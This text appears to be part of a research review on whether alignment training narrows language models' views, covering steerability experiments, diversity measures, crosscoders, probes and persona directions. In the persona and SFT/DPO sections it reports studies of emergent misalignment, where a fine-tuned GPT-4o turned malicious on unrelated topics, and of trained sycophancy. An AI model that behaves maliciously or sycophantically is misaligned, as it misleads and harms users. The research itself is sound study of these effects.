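A measure of output diversity can change substantially even when a model's concepts do not. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, first in a plain request and then with an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery. For each model, they calculated the effective rank of its answers' embeddings, which measures how many directions the answers vary in. The average rose from 17.4 to 28.9, although the models had the same weights in both conditions and so can't have acquired new concepts. The answers may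 not even have contained more ideas, since the increase in the effective number of distinct ideas, from 3.34 to 3.99, was not statistically significant.

If a new instruction can raise a diversity score by two-thirds without changing the model, a fall in the same score after alignment might also have a shallow cause, such as a change in which of its existing ideas the model produces when the prompt doesn't ask for any in particular. The text alone can't rule out a deeper cause either. A model could learn to recite the same five views on ageing parents while the distinctions between those views weakened in its activations, and its answers would still score as balanced on every measure described here.

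Researchers have to examine the activations to tell these cases apart, but measuring activations introduces its own artefacts. For instance, a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of activation directions for two models at once, can make a concept appear unique to one model when both have it.

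## Can an aligned model still take up views it no longer volunteers?

Researchers can test whether a model can still argue for a view it no longer volunteers by asking it to. If a model advises nearly every daughter to put her own life first, but makes a good case for filial duty whenever asked, then alignment has changed its default advice and perhaps little else.

Early studies of models' opinions mostly reported the answers models gave by default. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in Pew Research's surveys of Americans. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through reinforcement learning, expressed the dominant view of certain groups and left out the disagreement within them. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, but that figure can't show whether the model could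 still have answered as one of his critics.

### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether a model whose default answers favor one side still favors it when asked to take a particular view. They used the 2,953 everyday questions in CDEval. Each question offers two options from opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individual autonomy versus loyalty to a group. One question, for example, asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

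For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of the model towards each end, making twelve runs per model. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. Each run used only 219 to 254 questions, repeated over three epochs, and in the main runs the same side was always right. They kept all questions about work or family for testing.

The default test's prompt didn't mention any view. In the steering test, the prompt gave the model a principle, told the model to follow it without exception, and warned that any other answer would be wrong. In the recognition test, the model only had to identify which option matched the principle. To pass a steering or recognition question, a model had to choose correctly for both principles, so a model that always picked the same option would score zero.

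The table shows averages over the twelve Llama 3.1 runs, on questions not used in training. An AI judge scored the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Test | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
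| Free text: default (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: follows instructions (7 = fully) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The loss extended to subjects that the training didn't cover. On family questions, the models took the trained side 99 per cent of the time and followed both instructions 1 per cent of the time. So a model that learned individualism from questions about education and lifestyle would probably not pick the dutiful option for the woman with ageing parents, even when told to.

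In the mathematics of RLHF, each prompt is separate, so there was no reason to expect a model's tendency to choose one side to carry over to prompts requesting the other. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, and the tendency did carry over.

Defaults changed much faster than steerability. Under SFT, the models took the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small part of the first epoch. Llama could still follow both instructions on 27 per cent of questions after 48 updates, and on 0.7 per cent after 1,314. The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini separate the two effects more clearly. The default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent at β = 2 and fell below 25 per cent at β = 0.05. (The paper reports these settings as 1/β, or 0.5 and 20.) Two models with the same one-sided default can therefore differ greatly in what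 they will say on request.

The RLHF runs are harder to interpret. Default collapse rose from 52 per cent at β = 0.2 to above 90 per cent at most settings of 0.02 and below, as the theory predicts. In free text, however, the models with the weakest penalty were more steerable than those at β = 0.1, when one would expect them to be less so. One possible reason is that the penalty applied only to the relative odds of the two options, so it did not stop the model from drifting towards other text. At β = 0.1, the trained models put only 13 per cent of their next-word probability on the two answer letters, and the judge rejected almost a third of their free-text answers as malformed. Ordinary RLHF penalises drift in the whole answer and should prevent much of this.

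Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on divided preferences. When 75 per cent of the labels favoured one side, the reward model scored that side higher on nearly every question. At the weakest penalty, default collapse was then 93 per cent, about the same as the 92 per cent with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, it was 70 per cent. But the researchers had reversed the labels on randomly chosen questions, so the dissent looked like noise. A real minority that always took the collectivist side on questions about parents, for example, would have given the reward model a pattern to learn.

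### Did the models lose the knowledge or the habit?

Most of the steering failures came with recognition failures, so Dierking and colleagues count them as "can't" rather than "won't" failures.

The low recognition scores don't necessarily mean that the model could no longer distinguish the two views. A model that guessed each time would get both principles right on about a quarter of the questions. After SFT, Llama did so on only 11 per cent, so it wasn't just guessing. Most likely it kept choosing the trained option even when the prompt asked only which option matched a principle. If so, the recognition test was detecting the same habit as the steering test.

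A second experiment, on Pew survey questions, gives more reason for doubt. The two sides were the majority positions of opposing groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Before one-sided training, the model followed both groups' positions when instructed on 46 per cent of political questions but passed the recognition test on only 13 per cent. If a model had to pass that test to follow an instruction, the first figure could not be so much higher than the second. One-sided training then lowered steerability from 46 to 31 per cent and raised recognition from 13 to 33 per cent.

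Free-text answers are a better guide to how well the model can still take up an opposing view. By update 1,314, Llama almost never chose the opposing option when told to. When it had to write its own answer from the opposing side, it scored 4.89 out of 7 for agreement with that side, down from 6.28 before training. Its answers still favored that side, but much more weakly. A daughter who wants to hear what a believer in filial duty would tell her would get a half-hearted version.

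After training on recognition questions, steerability recovered to 94 per cent on work and 93 per cent on family. The questions covered both sides, but again none was about work or family. A couple of hundred such questions could hardly have taught a model from scratch what loyalty to a group requires at home, so most of that knowledge must have survived the one-sided training. The recovery was not clean in every run. In one of the twelve, the default stayed on the trained side for only 35 per cent of questions, and in another, only 21 per cent of the free-text answers were usable.

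It is therefore too strong to say that these models can't take up views they no longer volunteer. They had acquired a tendency that overrode the instruction in one format and weakened their answers in another.

### How much one-sided training says about real assistants

Developers train ordinary assistants on many requests to follow instructions, summarise opposing arguments or write in somebody else's voice. Training on these requests rewards a model for producing views other than its default. Dierking and colleagues left them out and used hundreds of questions that all favour the same side of one value, to isolate the effect of a one-sided signal. They say their set-up isn't meant to describe deployed models.

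Their starting models may be more informative on that point than their trained ones. OpenAI had already post-trained and released GPT-4.1 mini before the experiment, and the model was still highly steerable at the start. It could choose either side of an everyday dilemma when told to, whatever post-training had done to its default.

However, Dierking and colleagues report that the paper introducing Spectrum Tuning, a training method meant to preserve variety, found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. Those tasks ask a model to imitate a particular person from a few of that person's answers, which is much harder than choosing between two labelled options. The low starting scores on the Pew questions fit this pattern. A model answering as a very conservative Republican must first work out what such a person thinks, whereas a CDEval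 prompt states the principle to follow.

So the experiments show that standard training methods can take away steerability, but not that training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness usually does. They are probably most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a finished model on a narrow set of one-sided examples, such as thousands of customer replies that all recommend the cautious choice.

### Describing opinions and simulating them

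A model can also show that it has information about a view without adopting it, by estimating how many people hold it. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a group's opinions out of five post-trained models: asking for percentages, asking for a string of 30 simulated answers, and reading the probabilities that the model gave to each option as its next word. Santurkar and colleagues had used the third method.

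A model's next-word probabilities can be wrong even when it has the correct information. In one test, the prompt stated a biased coin's probability of landing heads and asked the model to simulate a flip. The model's next-word probabilities for "H" and "T" were badly off, but it came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the probability.

For surveys, Meister and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the true and estimated shares:

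TV = ½ Σ_i |y_i − ŷ_i|

If 60 per cent of a group would tell the daughter to move and the model's figure is 98 per cent, the model is off by 0.38 on each of the two options, and its total error is also 0.38. The table gives average errors over three sets of questions, which cover US opinion, opinion in different countries, and interest in books.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 written answers | Next-word probabilities |
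|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363. The next-word probabilities were less accurate than this, while every model's stated percentages were more accurate. On the two sets of questions that human volunteers also attempted, GPT-4's percentages were more accurate than the volunteers' (0.204 against 0.250), though people are known to be poor at guessing what others think.

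The error was 9 to 44 per cent larger for written answers than for stated percentages, a difference Meister and colleagues call the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of this gap comes from the small sample, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an error of 0.115. The much larger gap for next-word probabilities can't come from sampling, because those probabilities were measured without drawing samples.

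GPT-4 also retained minority answers in its next-word probabilities. Rescaling those probabilities with a temperature setting cut the error from 0.550 to 0.273, so their relative sizes must still have contained much of the right information. Rescaling barely helped Llama 3 70B (0.495 to 0.469), whose probabilities seem to have lost more of that information.

Several papers from 2026 find the same gap in newer models. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on cognition experiments. In the vast majority of them, the distributions Gemini 3.1 Pro stated were closer to human answers than its answers over ten repeated runs were. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same tendency on nine tasks, but with an exception. Centaur-70B, a model trained on human behaviour, ranked second when simulating people and last when describing them. A model can be better at describing a population than at acting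 as its members, or the reverse, depending on what it was trained to do.

All five of Meister's models were post-trained, so her results can't show whether post-training created the gap. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares base models with instruction-tuned ones and traces the failure to post-training, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training in values.

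A model that accurately states what percentage of a group holds a view can still simulate the group's members poorly. When Meister and colleagues asked models to simulate Democrats choosing books, the models answered "very likely to read" 25 per cent of the time and "very unlikely" 13 per cent of the time. Real Democrats gave those answers 12 and 33 per cent of the time. In effect, the models simulated a stereotype of the well-read liberal. Giving them the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced the error. The models could evidently use such information but did not produce it when given only the group's label, which is a different problem from training having suppressed a view.

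### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used models' ability to describe a distribution to get more varied text. They prompted a model for five answers, each with its probability. They could also request answers with a probability below 0.10, which pushes the model towards rarer ones. On poems, stories and jokes, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of a plain request, and larger models gained more than smaller ones.

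One argument is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to whatever the prompt requests. The typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one familiar joke, but the typical reply to a request for five jokes is five different ones, so even a very predictable model has to include jokes other than its most likely one.

On a poem task, the base model of Tülu 3 70B had a diversity of 45.4 per cent. With plain requests, this fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. With the new prompt, it stayed at around 30 per cent, so after DPO the model kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity instead of less than a quarter. The weights were identical under both prompts, so much of the apparent loss depended on how people asked.

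The scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because each set of 30 answers came from six lists of five. A model that wrote the same five jokes in every list would give every user the same jokes, yet 83 per cent of the pairs among its 30 answers would differ. A test with the names of US states is more convincing. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

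It is less clear that the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that asking for answers with probabilities does about as well as asking for a full list without them, or slightly worse. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 90 per cent of the possibilities with a plain list and 84 per cent with probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' own human ratings, a plain list produced nearly all of the improvement for jokes but little of it for stories.

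Verbalized Sampling doesn't recover all the lost diversity. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put some of a base model's original layers back into the post-trained model. The restored model gave more varied correct answers than the unmodified one, even when both used Verbalized Sampling. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trained a model to draw its answers from the distribution it states. This removed 36 per cent of the excess error, while Verbalized Sampling removed at most 12 per cent. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and Verbalized Sampling works better on large models.

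Most of these tests involve jokes, poems or lists of facts, and none requires a model to defend a moral position. The closest is a simulation in which one model played a person and another tried to persuade that person to donate to charity. With Verbalized Sampling, the simulated people resisted or changed their minds more realistically, and their donations were closer to those of the real participants. A list of five answers to the question about ageing parents would very likely include moving back, but it wouldn't show whether the model could sustain that view through a long conversation.

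### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Zhang and colleagues also propose a cause of the collapse, typicality bias, which is a tendency of raters to prefer familiar-sounding text. They model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and α measures how strongly raters favour text that the starting model already finds likely. Putting this reward into the RLHF optimum gives

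π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Between equally good answers, whose proportions RLHF would otherwise preserve, typicality bias therefore favours the more common one.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public set of ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same score for correctness. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7, and a starting split of 60 to 40 between equally good answers becomes 94 to 6.

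That calculation is valid only for very short answers. The estimate of α uses the average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, the matching value of α is 200 times smaller, γ is about 1.03, and the 60–40 split hardly changes. A weaker penalty would increase the effect, but the effect still looks much smaller than the headline estimate. Raters may also have found the more typical answers clearer or better organised, which would be a sound reason to prefer them even when the answers were equally correct.

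The Tülu results also limit how much typicality bias in preference data can explain. With plain requests, 71 per cent of the diversity lost between the base model and DPO was already gone after SFT, before any training on preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues call the bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but their evidence better supports calling it a contributing cause that matters most where many short answers are equally good.

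### When is a view lost?

If a different prompt brings a view back while the weights stay the same, training has only made that view harder to elicit. By this standard, aligned models retain much of the variety they don't show by default. It returns when the prompt includes the principle to follow, a request for several answers or a few real examples.

A model can also retain a view that users can't get it to express. On multiple-choice questions, even a forceful instruction failed to make the one-sided Llama models take up the view they no longer volunteered, but a little retraining succeeded. To show that a model had lost a view, researchers would have to find that retraining it to express that view took as long as teaching the view to a model that had never had it. Nobody has published that comparison for value alignment.

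Whether an aligned model can still take up the other view seems to depend above all on whether training ever rewards it for expressing that view on request. One-sided training never did, and steerability collapsed. A modest amount of practice with both sides restored steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. The amount of training also matters, because the default changes long before steerability is lost. A developer who stops soon after the default has changed, or keeps a strong KL penalty, will probably lose much less steerability.

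An aligned model may be less likely to take up views that raters dislike even when a user explicitly asks for them, and existing tests hardly cover such views. Both options in every CDEval question are reasonable, so a model has little reason to refuse either. Meister and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, partly because models often refuse to write at length on controversial subjects. If researchers choose questions that models are willing to answer, their results will understate how often models refuse outright.

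## What changes inside the model?

A model may encode a view even if no prompt gets it to argue for that view. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out. Some measure how much of the available space the activations fill, without interpreting any part of it. Others compare how the same model represents one concept before and after post-training.

### How many directions the activations use

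Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers at every layer for each token it processes. Each list of numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and thousands of texts give a cloud of points. If the cloud is long and thin, nearly all the differences between texts lie along a few directions, whereas in a rounder cloud they are spread over many. Effective rank estimates how many directions the differences are spread over.

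Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use a version of it named RankMe. They take the last layer's activations at the last token of each text and find the perpendicular directions along which these vary most. If p_i is the share of the total variance that lies along direction i, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

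The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, and the exponential converts it into a number of directions. Four equal shares give a rank of 4, and two equal shares give a rank of 2. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17 and a rank of about 1.18, even though the activations vary in four directions.

Li and colleagues tracked this number through the post-training of Tülu 3.1 8B, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B and goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell during RLVR. Most of the training on values happens during SFT and DPO, so one would expect the opposite pattern if that training shrank the space.

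Li and colleagues suggest that rank rises under DPO because its objective has the same form as contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell matching examples from non-matching ones. Contrastive learning also raises the rank of image models. DPO rewards the model for separating the preferred answer from the rejected one, which, if they are right, leads it to preserve the difference between the two kinds of answer. They did not test this explanation directly.

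The post-training result comes from a single series of models, but it contrasts with what happens to the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 became much less varied after SFT and again after DPO. That model differs in size and somewhat in recipe from the one whose activations were measured, so the comparison is rough, but the rank of the activations seems to rise in the same two stages in which the answers become more alike. Both rank and variety fell only under RLVR, after which the trained model solved fewer competition problems in 256 attempts than before, a sign that its answers had become less varied. Li and colleagues infer from the RLVR stage that a higher rank helps a model search more widely for solutions. The SFT and DPO stages don't fit that explanation well, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mostly correlational.

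### Why rank can rise while answers converge

Given the same prompt, a model computes the same activations every time until it picks its first word. A hundred answers to the daughter who asks about moving back therefore all start from the same point in activation space. They differ only because the model picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it computes, and different words lead to different later activations.

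Effective rank compares the points for different texts. Imagine a model that always tells the daughter to stay and always gives the same recipe to anyone who asks for pasta. It has no variety at all on either prompt. Its activations could still spread over hundreds of directions, because a question about parents and a question about pasta are different inputs. (The effective rank that Schaeffer and colleagues calculated for metaphors is another quantity again. It describes the spread of finished answers, as measured by a separate embedding model.)

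The rank also can't show which concepts survive. If training replaced one concept with another that had the same variance, the rank wouldn't change. It hardly changes when a concept with little variance disappears, either. In the example above, removing one of the directions with a share of 0.01 lowers the rank from 1.18 to 1.12, even if that direction was the only one that encoded a duty to parents.

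Directions with little variance can matter a great deal to a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B fell from 97.0 to 15.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 96.6 per cent. They take this as a reason to use a measure that covers every direction, such as RankMe. But RankMe weights each direction by its variance, so it gives the most weight to the ten directions whose removal barely affected accuracy on this test.

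A model's rank can fall while its performance improves. During the pretraining of the OLMo and Pythia models, the rank dropped, grew to two or three times its size, then fell again. In that last phase, performance improved as the rank fell, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply. So we can't conclude from the fall under RLVR that the model forgot anything, or from the rise under SFT and DPO that it kept every view it had.

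### Concepts that seem to vanish

To follow particular concepts, researchers need a way of matching a concept in the base model with the same concept in the chat model. A crosscoder does this by learning one dictionary for both. In Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, the two models are the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and the dictionary has 73,728 entries, or latents. Each latent j has a strength f_j(x) on a text x, which the two models share, and a separate direction d_j for each model. The crosscoder approximates the activations h of both models as sums over the latents, plus a constant b:

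h_base(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,chat + b_chat

Only about 100 latents are active at a time, so that each might represent something recognisable. A latent whose direction has length zero in the base model contributes nothing there, so it looks like a concept that chat training added. If the direction has length zero in the chat model instead, the latent looks like a concept that chat training removed. These base-only latents are the most relevant to whether alignment narrows a model.

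Earlier crosscoders limited the number of active latents with a penalty equal to f_j(x) times the combined length of the two directions. Minder and colleagues found that this penalty produces false differences in two ways. For example, when a concept is present in both models but weaker in one, the penalty can shrink the weaker direction to zero.

The other artefact arises because one shared latent can incur the same training penalty as two separate ones. Suppose both models encode a duty to parents along a direction of length 1. A single shared latent incurs a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. Two latents, one with a direction only in the base model and one with a direction only in the chat model, incur a total of f × (1 + 0) + f × (0 + 1) = 2f and reproduce the activations just as well. Training therefore does not favour the shared latent. If the crosscoder learns the two separate latents, a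 researcher will see one concept lost and another gained, although both models encode the same concept.

Minder and colleagues checked the chat-only latents by measuring how well each one's direction also explained the base model's activations. They fitted the best scale for each latent in both models, then divided the base model's scale by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. They also trained a second crosscoder, which drops the length penalty and keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text.

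| Gemma 2 2B | Crosscoder with length penalty | Crosscoder keeping the strongest latents |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the concepts that chat training appeared to create were therefore largely present in the base model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was half.

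The first row matters more for the question of loss. Chat training appears to have removed more than a thousand concepts according to the older method, and five according to the newer one. The count of five is not reliable either. The newer method favours shared latents because it ranks latents by their combined contribution to both models, so a shared latent that improves the fit by 0.6 in each model ranks above a base-only latent that improves it by 1.0 in one. The chat model's activations are also larger overall, which makes directions in the base model look relatively short and base-only latents harder to find.

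Minder and colleagues also ran their check only on the chat-only latents, and say they left the base-only ones relatively unexplored. In the older crosscoder, they did find 109 pairs in which a base-only and a chat-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction, as the splitting account predicts. Even if all of these pairs are artefacts, they explain at most 109 of the 1,437 apparent losses.

In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. Minder and colleagues conclude that the models encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. Alignment might likewise preserve a model's direction for a duty to parents but stop it from being active when somebody asks for advice. The model would then show default collapse while still representing the concept.

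The 134 chat-only latents in the newer crosscoder mostly relate to the assistant's role. Some respond to requests for dangerous instructions, some to false statements by the user, and one to questions about the model's own feelings. Forty per cent of them are active mainly on the chat template's markers. Minder and colleagues also fed the base model's activations into the chat model's upper layers, replacing them with the chat model's own activations only at those markers. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's normal predictions as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did. The result is consistent with Yun and colleagues' finding that the same model writes more varied text without the template.

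A crosscoder's dictionary is also incomplete. When Minder and colleagues added every latent, they closed only 59 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses, so the dictionary misses much of what chat training changed. They studied mainly the middle layers of small models, and their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates on different texts.

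### Rewriting and reweighting

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gave an early example of training that changes a model's behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism in place. The researchers used DPO to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write less toxic text. They had first located vectors in its weights that promote toxic words, and DPO barely altered them. The model had instead learned small shifts in its activations that kept it from triggering these vectors. The researchers could bring the toxicity back by making the vectors easier to trigger again.

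That result says little about SFT, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compare with DPO. They chose two unwanted behaviours, repetition (getting stuck in a loop of the same words) and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each, they selected a few dozen units in the network whose activity best predicted the behaviour, and then found the main directions in which those units vary when it occurs. After further training, they measured how far these directions had turned:

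S = (1/r) ‖U_aᵀ U_b‖²

U_a and U_b contain the r directions before and after training, and S is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two sets. S is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. For a single direction that turns by 30 degrees, S is 0.75.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B both towards and away from each behaviour. The paper reports two behavioural scores for each run, and the table shows the second.

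| Training | Overlap, towards | Overlap, away | Behaviour score, towards | Behaviour score, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, SFT | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Repetition, DPO | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Sycophancy, SFT | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

On average, the overlap with the base model was 0.94 after DPO (a turn of about 8 degrees) and 0.75 after SFT (about 25 degrees). Running DPO after SFT did not undo the turn. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to "rewrite" the geometry behind a behaviour, while reward training mostly "reweights" it. Reweighting means that the model keeps the directions but enters that region more or less often, or that the region affects the output more or less strongly.

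The behaviour scores make this less clear-cut. The SFT models that learned to be sycophantic scored 0.65 and those that learned not to be scored 0.33, while the two groups of DPO models scored almost the same, and on repetition they finished in the wrong order. DPO may have preserved the geometry partly because it changed the behaviour so little. Testing this would require comparing SFT and DPO runs that changed the behaviour by the same amount.

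"Rewriting" may also be too strong a word for what SFT did. Wang and colleagues tested how well the base model's original directions still separated examples of the behaviour from other text in the trained model. After SFT, the original directions did this 81 to 97 per cent as well as the model's new ones, so the old distinction was still readable even where the main directions had turned.

The paper's abstract refers to reward optimisation and its conclusion to reinforcement learning, but the reward training in these runs is DPO. If the pattern holds more widely, it would be consistent with the Olmo 3 results, in which SFT caused much of the loss of output diversity. But looping text is a malfunction and sycophancy is a readiness to adopt any opinion the user holds, so neither is a perspective that a model could lose.

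### Encoded but not used

A model can encode a distinction clearly but fail to use it when it answers. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property of a text from the model's activations. If the probe predicts the property correctly when the model's answers get it wrong, the activations contained information that the model didn't use in its answers.

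Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, made this comparison in six open base models and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters came from a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often rated human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering their sensitivity by 0.34 on average. Sensitivity is a standard measure from psychology that is 0 when a judge can't tell two categories apart.

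Post-training helped on a second task, in which the models had to say whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes could detect almost perfectly from every model's activations whether a statement was true, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers, and post-training fixed that. So the same kind of training can connect a model's answers to what it encodes or disconnect them, depending on the judgement.

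Laubrock then looked for where the change happens by swapping activations between versions of a model from different training stages. From the middle layers upwards, swapping the activations at the positions after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its reply, transferred the change. Swapping the activations of the text itself did not transfer it at that depth, though in some cases it did in lower layers. For authorship, the weights responsible were in the early layers, so post-training had changed more than the last step before the answer. In a separate experiment, 2,000 labelled examples were enough to change the direction of the answers but had little effect on what probes could read from the text.

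Laubrock's experiments test judgements with a right answer, such as who wrote a newspaper article, rather than perspectives. They still weaken the inference that the one-sided Llama models lacked knowledge when they failed to recognise which option matched a principle. The results show that a model can answer such a question worse than chance even when the relevant distinction is clearly present in its activations.

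### Personas

Other researchers look for directions that correspond to whole characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on wrong answers in narrow fields, which had also made it malicious on unrelated subjects. They found a latent for a toxic persona that became more active after the fine-tuning. Strengthening this latent produced the bad behaviour in the original model, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour in the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored the model. The persona seems to have come from pretraining, because the same latent responds to the speech of morally dubious people in the pretraining data.

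*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the typical activations of several post-trained models for each of a large range of roles. The roles differed most along a direction that runs from the ordinary helpful assistant to characters quite unlike it. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to identify as someone else. Base models also have this axis, and in them it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

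Both papers suggest that post-training places a model at one point in a space of characters mostly inherited from pretraining, and that other characters remain within reach. That is encouraging for anyone who worries that alignment has erased them, but neither paper counts how many distinct characters a model encodes before and after alignment. A persona is also a poor stand-in for an opinion, since a consultant and a hermit may agree entirely about who should look after the daughter's parents.

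### Political, moral and cultural views

Only one published study seems to have looked for a contested perspective inside the same model before and after post-training. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined partisan politics in Llama 3.1 8B. It used a probe from earlier work that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text using the activations in layer 18 of the Instruct (post-trained) version. The probe was trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one tweet from each party, it correctly identifies the Republican one about 93 per cent of the time.

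The probe defines a direction along which any activation has a score, positive for Republican and negative for Democratic. Tam gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, most about politics, history or science and some about neutral subjects such as cooking a steak.

| Text | Model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 prompts | Base | 0.101 | 0.235 | −0.500 to 1.253 |
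| 84 prompts | Instruct | 0.169 | 0.070 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Democratic tweets | Instruct | −0.086 | 0.073 | |
| Republican tweets | Instruct | 0.080 | 0.097 | |

The base model's scores covered more than four times the range of the Instruct model's, and its text was more partisan. When a prompt began with what the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank) promotes, the base model continued in the foundation's voice, while the Instruct model described it from the outside and listed its positions. Tam concludes that alignment compresses the partisan signal but leaves the underlying structure intact.

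Much of this conclusion rests on a direction derived from the Instruct model alone. The base model may encode partisanship along a somewhat different direction, and Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. Without a probe trained on the base model, nobody can say whether its partisan structure was stronger, weaker or the same.

The scores on the prompts also seem to reflect something besides politics. The Instruct model's average is twice that of a Republican tweet, yet its answers were neutral. Similar models also don't lean Republican when researchers make them choose. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put survey questions to three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, including the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The base models were mostly near the political centre, with an almost even mix of liberal and conservative positions, and the tuned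 versions were close to strong Democrats. Tam attributes such findings to the forced choice, which rules out a balanced answer. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why neutral text scores as more Republican than Republican tweets. An unfinished sentence differs from a tweet in many ways, and the probe may be detecting some of those differences.

The most solid result is the probe's accuracy on the tweets. The Instruct model still separates the language of the two parties very well after post-training, so alignment can't have erased the distinction. Its scores on the prompts may be narrower simply because it is about to write a neutral overview, while the base model is about to write a partisan continuation. If so, the narrower scores are an internal sign of default collapse.

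Tam also broke the partisan direction down into latents and identified five with recognisable content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. On the 84 prompts, these were occasionally active in the base model and never in the Instruct model. From this and from experiments that strengthened individual latents, she concludes that alignment cuts the causal path from partisan structure to output. But in the earlier work, strengthening the whole direction in the same Instruct model made its text more partisan, though not always towards the expected party. The partisan structure must therefore still be able to affect the text, even if not through those five latents.

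The evidence on culture is thinner. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) probed aligned models for differences between countries' values. Probes of the early layers explained between 6 and 14 per cent of the variation, but the figure for the late layers was negative. The paper interprets this as alignment inverting the cultural signal. However, a negative figure only means that the probe predicted worse than guessing the average would have, which can also happen when a probe has fitted noise in its training data. The paper allows for other interpretations and notes that it had no base model for comparison, so the same pattern might have existed before alignment.

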